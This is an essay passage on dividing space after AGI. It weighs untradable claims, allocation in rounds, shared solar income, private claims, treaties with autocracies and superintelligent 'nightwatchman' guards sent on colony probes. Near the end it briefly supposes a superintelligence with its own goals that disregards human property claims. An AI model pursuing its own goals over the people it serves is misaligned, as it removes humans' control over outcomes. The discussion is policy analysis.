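In July 2026, a critic of the epilogue argued that tradable claims would turn the distribution of wealth when AGI arrived into a permanent distribution of space. The critic thought Plan A was better than almost any future we are likely to get, but objected to the idea that a permanent underclass would be acceptable as long as its members were rich by today's standards.

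A second mansion usually adds less to someone's life than the first, but a second galaxy may add as much as the first because its energy could keep a mind running for longer. Someone with a thousand galaxies might live up to a thousand times as long as someone with one. The person with one galaxy would still live for an extraordinarily long time, but would die much sooner because of who held wealth in a particular decade.

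People would also behave worse beforehand if they expected their holdings on the day AGI arrived to settle their position for ever. They would have a reason to take reckless risks and to oppose any safety rule that might delay their gains. In Maresca's model, households save heavily in response to a milder version of the same incentive.

One remedy is to make the claims untradable. Owners could not sell them, borrow against them or grant thousand-year leases on them. Similarly, most countries ban people from selling their organs, and US law stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits. Owners could still sell what their part of space produced. The rule would need careful drafting, because a contract to hand over everything a galaxy produced for a billion years would amount to a sale. Limiting contracts to, say, 50 years would let owners change their minds. The drawback is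 that the rule would block some trades that both sides wanted, though the law could allow equal swaps.

The critic's other remedy is to allocate space in rounds. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and each further band of 1,000 light years through some later contest or civic process. The first zone contains millions of stars but covers only about one part in 2,500 of the Milky Way's disc. Even if the rich got all of it, almost all of the galaxy would remain open, and people could correct mistakes between rounds.

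But the winners of the first round would have a large advantage in the second. They could use their resources to make themselves more intelligent, or to create copies of themselves who would also claim a share. Officials could treat all copies of a person as one claimant, but it would be harder to decide what to do about a million children raised to share a parent's views. Much as with votes in a growing coalition, counting everyone would reward rapid reproduction, but counting only the original people would leave out newcomers with a good claim.

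Another option is to share income from space without dividing it into private plots. *Splitting the Sun Equally* suggests treating the Sun's output as a common resource that pays everyone a basic income, as Alaska's oil does for its residents. Each person's equal share would be more than 2,000 times the power all of humanity uses today. According to the essay, legal obstacles could hold back solar power in space while it is still rare, even though a company that collected just 1 per cent of the Sun's unused light would make energy much cheaper for everyone. Governments could avoid this by charging only once collectors began to compete for sunlight, but they would still need a common authority to collect the money.

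### The case for medium-sized private claims

MacAskill fears a rule of "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to grab resources holds them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib are much less worried about who owns space first. They think clear, individual, medium-sized private claims tend to work best, even if people get them by arriving first. They compare the fear of permanent concentration to Marx's predictions about industry. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor US Steel dominates its world market today.

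They attribute this to trade, which moves resources to whoever can use them most profitably. An owner who refuses to sell also risks losing out if high prices encourage someone to invent a substitute. Common ownership can weaken the incentive to develop a resource, because the person who does the work doesn't keep the gains.

Dividing space into very small claims causes trouble because any one owner can block a project that needs everyone's consent. Suppose a power station around a distant star needs agreement from a million owners, and each has a 99.999 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is about one in 22,000. With a hundred owners, it would be 99.9 per cent. This is a good argument against giving everyone a small share of every star, but a weaker one against giving each person a whole region.

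Letting people keep whatever they seize won't necessarily produce medium-sized claims. If one project is far ahead of the others, its claim could cover the solar system. The Homestead Act of 1862 let settlers in the American West claim land by living on and farming it, but limited each claim to 160 acres. Goldstein and Salib's proposal would need a similar limit, and an authority strong enough to enforce it against the leading country or company.

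The comparison with oil and steel also has limits. The US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, so market forces alone didn't end its dominance, and Goldstein and Salib themselves count such break-ups among the advantages of liberal democracy. Someone who hoards oil also risks being undercut by substitutes such as batteries. That risk is smaller for someone who hoards matter and energy in general, because any substitute would need matter and energy too.

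Trade tends to move resources to whoever can use them best, but it can still enrich whoever claimed them first. If a company seizes an asteroid that another firm can mine better, the second firm will buy or rent it, and the first company will keep the payment. Goldstein and Salib would correct the unequal wealth by taxing rich owners and paying poorer people. This could work well near Earth, but taxes may be harder to collect farther away.

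### When each party wants as much as possible

How far trade can correct a bad initial division of space depends on what the owners want. Suppose Ana owns 90 galaxies and Ben owns 10. If five galaxies are enough for all Ana wants to do, she may sell most of the others to Ben for music, company or a house in Paris, and he could end up with the larger share.

Now suppose Ana wants as many galaxies as possible full of cathedrals, and Ben wants as many as possible full of forests. Economists call their preferences linear, because each extra galaxy is worth as much to its owner as the last. If the galaxies are all alike, Ana won't accept fewer than she gives up, and Ben has nothing else she wants, so bargaining will leave their shares at 90 and 10.

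Ana and Ben can still gain from trade if they care about different things. Suppose animals suffer in Ben's forests, and Ana minds this as much as losing five galaxies. Ben could prevent the suffering, but he would lose one galaxy by doing so. If Ana gives him two galaxies in return, both get a future they prefer, though the division of space between them hardly changes.

Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore works better for owners whose wants are limited. A free market in claims would also favour people with unlimited wants, who would keep buying from those who already had all the space they wanted. They could eventually own most of space, whether they wanted to fill it with happy people or with monuments to themselves.

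Linear preferences also make treaties between rivals harder. A government that would be content with a fifth of space should prefer a guaranteed fifth to a one-in-five chance of everything, so it has a good reason to sign a treaty before anyone wins the race. A government that values each additional share of space equally would be indifferent between the two options, and might prefer to race if it thought its chance of winning was slightly better than one in five.

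### Enforcing claims across great distances

A claim to a galaxy is worth little if nobody can enforce it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that neighbouring galaxies might not learn of a conquest for millions of years, and that each would prefer to leave punishing the conqueror to others. Contracts would also be hard to enforce. If an owner in Andromeda broke an agreement with someone on Earth, the person on Earth might keep honouring it for two million years before finding out.

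The proposed solution, which Plan A's supplement on space mentions briefly, is to send a superintelligent guard, or "nightwatchman", with every spacecraft going to settle another star system. The guard would be strong enough to overpower the colony and would prevent it from seizing other people's resources. Forethought would also have it prevent settlers from causing vast suffering or using technology that could destroy the universe, if such technology is possible. Otherwise it would let them govern themselves. It might also enforce contracts and collect taxes, which would give Goldstein and Salib's redistribution a better chance of working.

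Forethought admits that the guards would need extensive surveillance, and that a fault in their common design could endanger every colony at once. Using several designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless there were very strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

Those rules could last longer than any human law has. Forethought suggests that legitimate authorities, perhaps including a vote of everyone, could update them. But collecting votes from distant galaxies would take millions of years, so the people who wrote the rules before the first launch would have far more say than anyone who came later. That is a good reason to delay decisions about space, as Forethought suggests, until more people have had time to consider them.

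### Autocracies with an empire for ever

A treaty that includes autocracies may give their rulers power over enormous numbers of future people. If countries divided space by their present populations, China would get about 17 per cent of it. If the treaty also let each government do as it liked in its own part, a Chinese dictator or his successors could rule about one in six of the people who ever live in space. Many dictatorships have ended because the dictator grew old or his generals turned on him, but advanced medicine and obedient AI could prevent both.

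Leaving autocracies out is also risky because a nuclear power with no stake in the future might try to stop the project by force. A treaty could give claims to individual citizens instead of governments, but a government that controlled its citizens could easily take those claims or dictate how they were used. Rules against slavery and a right to leave would protect people better if someone outside the country could enforce them. An autocrat would probably resist such rules, and might succeed if voting power were based on bargaining power.

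One compromise would give each country a share of the income from space but no right to govern anyone there. Settlers would live under common rules. A country's ruler could make his present subjects rich and keep control of his territory on Earth. He might accept this if he mainly feared losing what he already had, but probably not if he wanted as large an empire as possible.

### Whether property rights would survive

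All these plans for dividing space assume that somebody will respect the division. *On Owning Galaxies* attacks the idea that people will soon exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. It attributes this idea to Dwarkesh Patel and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, and blames it on a lack of imagination. A superintelligence with its own goals would have little reason to give shareholders galaxies. One that cared about people might see no reason to favour those who happened to own the right stock.

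People who expect property to survive reply that AI might follow lawful instructions from companies and governments. Existing institutions would then carry on, partly because their leaders benefit from them and partly because nobody would have time to design replacements. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander considers a future with less redistribution than today, in which a few immortal trillionaires control most of space but everyone else lives well. The disagreement is largely about what kind of AI developers will build, which economics can't settle.

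Human rulers might not respect the owners' rights either. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* points out that old aristocracies supplied the state with army officers and administrators. Once machines could do both jobs, the state wouldn't need its rich owners, and might see them as an obstacle. The essay predicts that the rich would lose such a conflict because they have less political power than people think, and suggests that a war could trigger it.

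That prediction is less certain where owners control the companies whose AI runs the army. But a small investor would have little power whichever side won, because neither would need her consent. Her claim to a galaxy would be safer if she also had a say over the machines meant to protect it.
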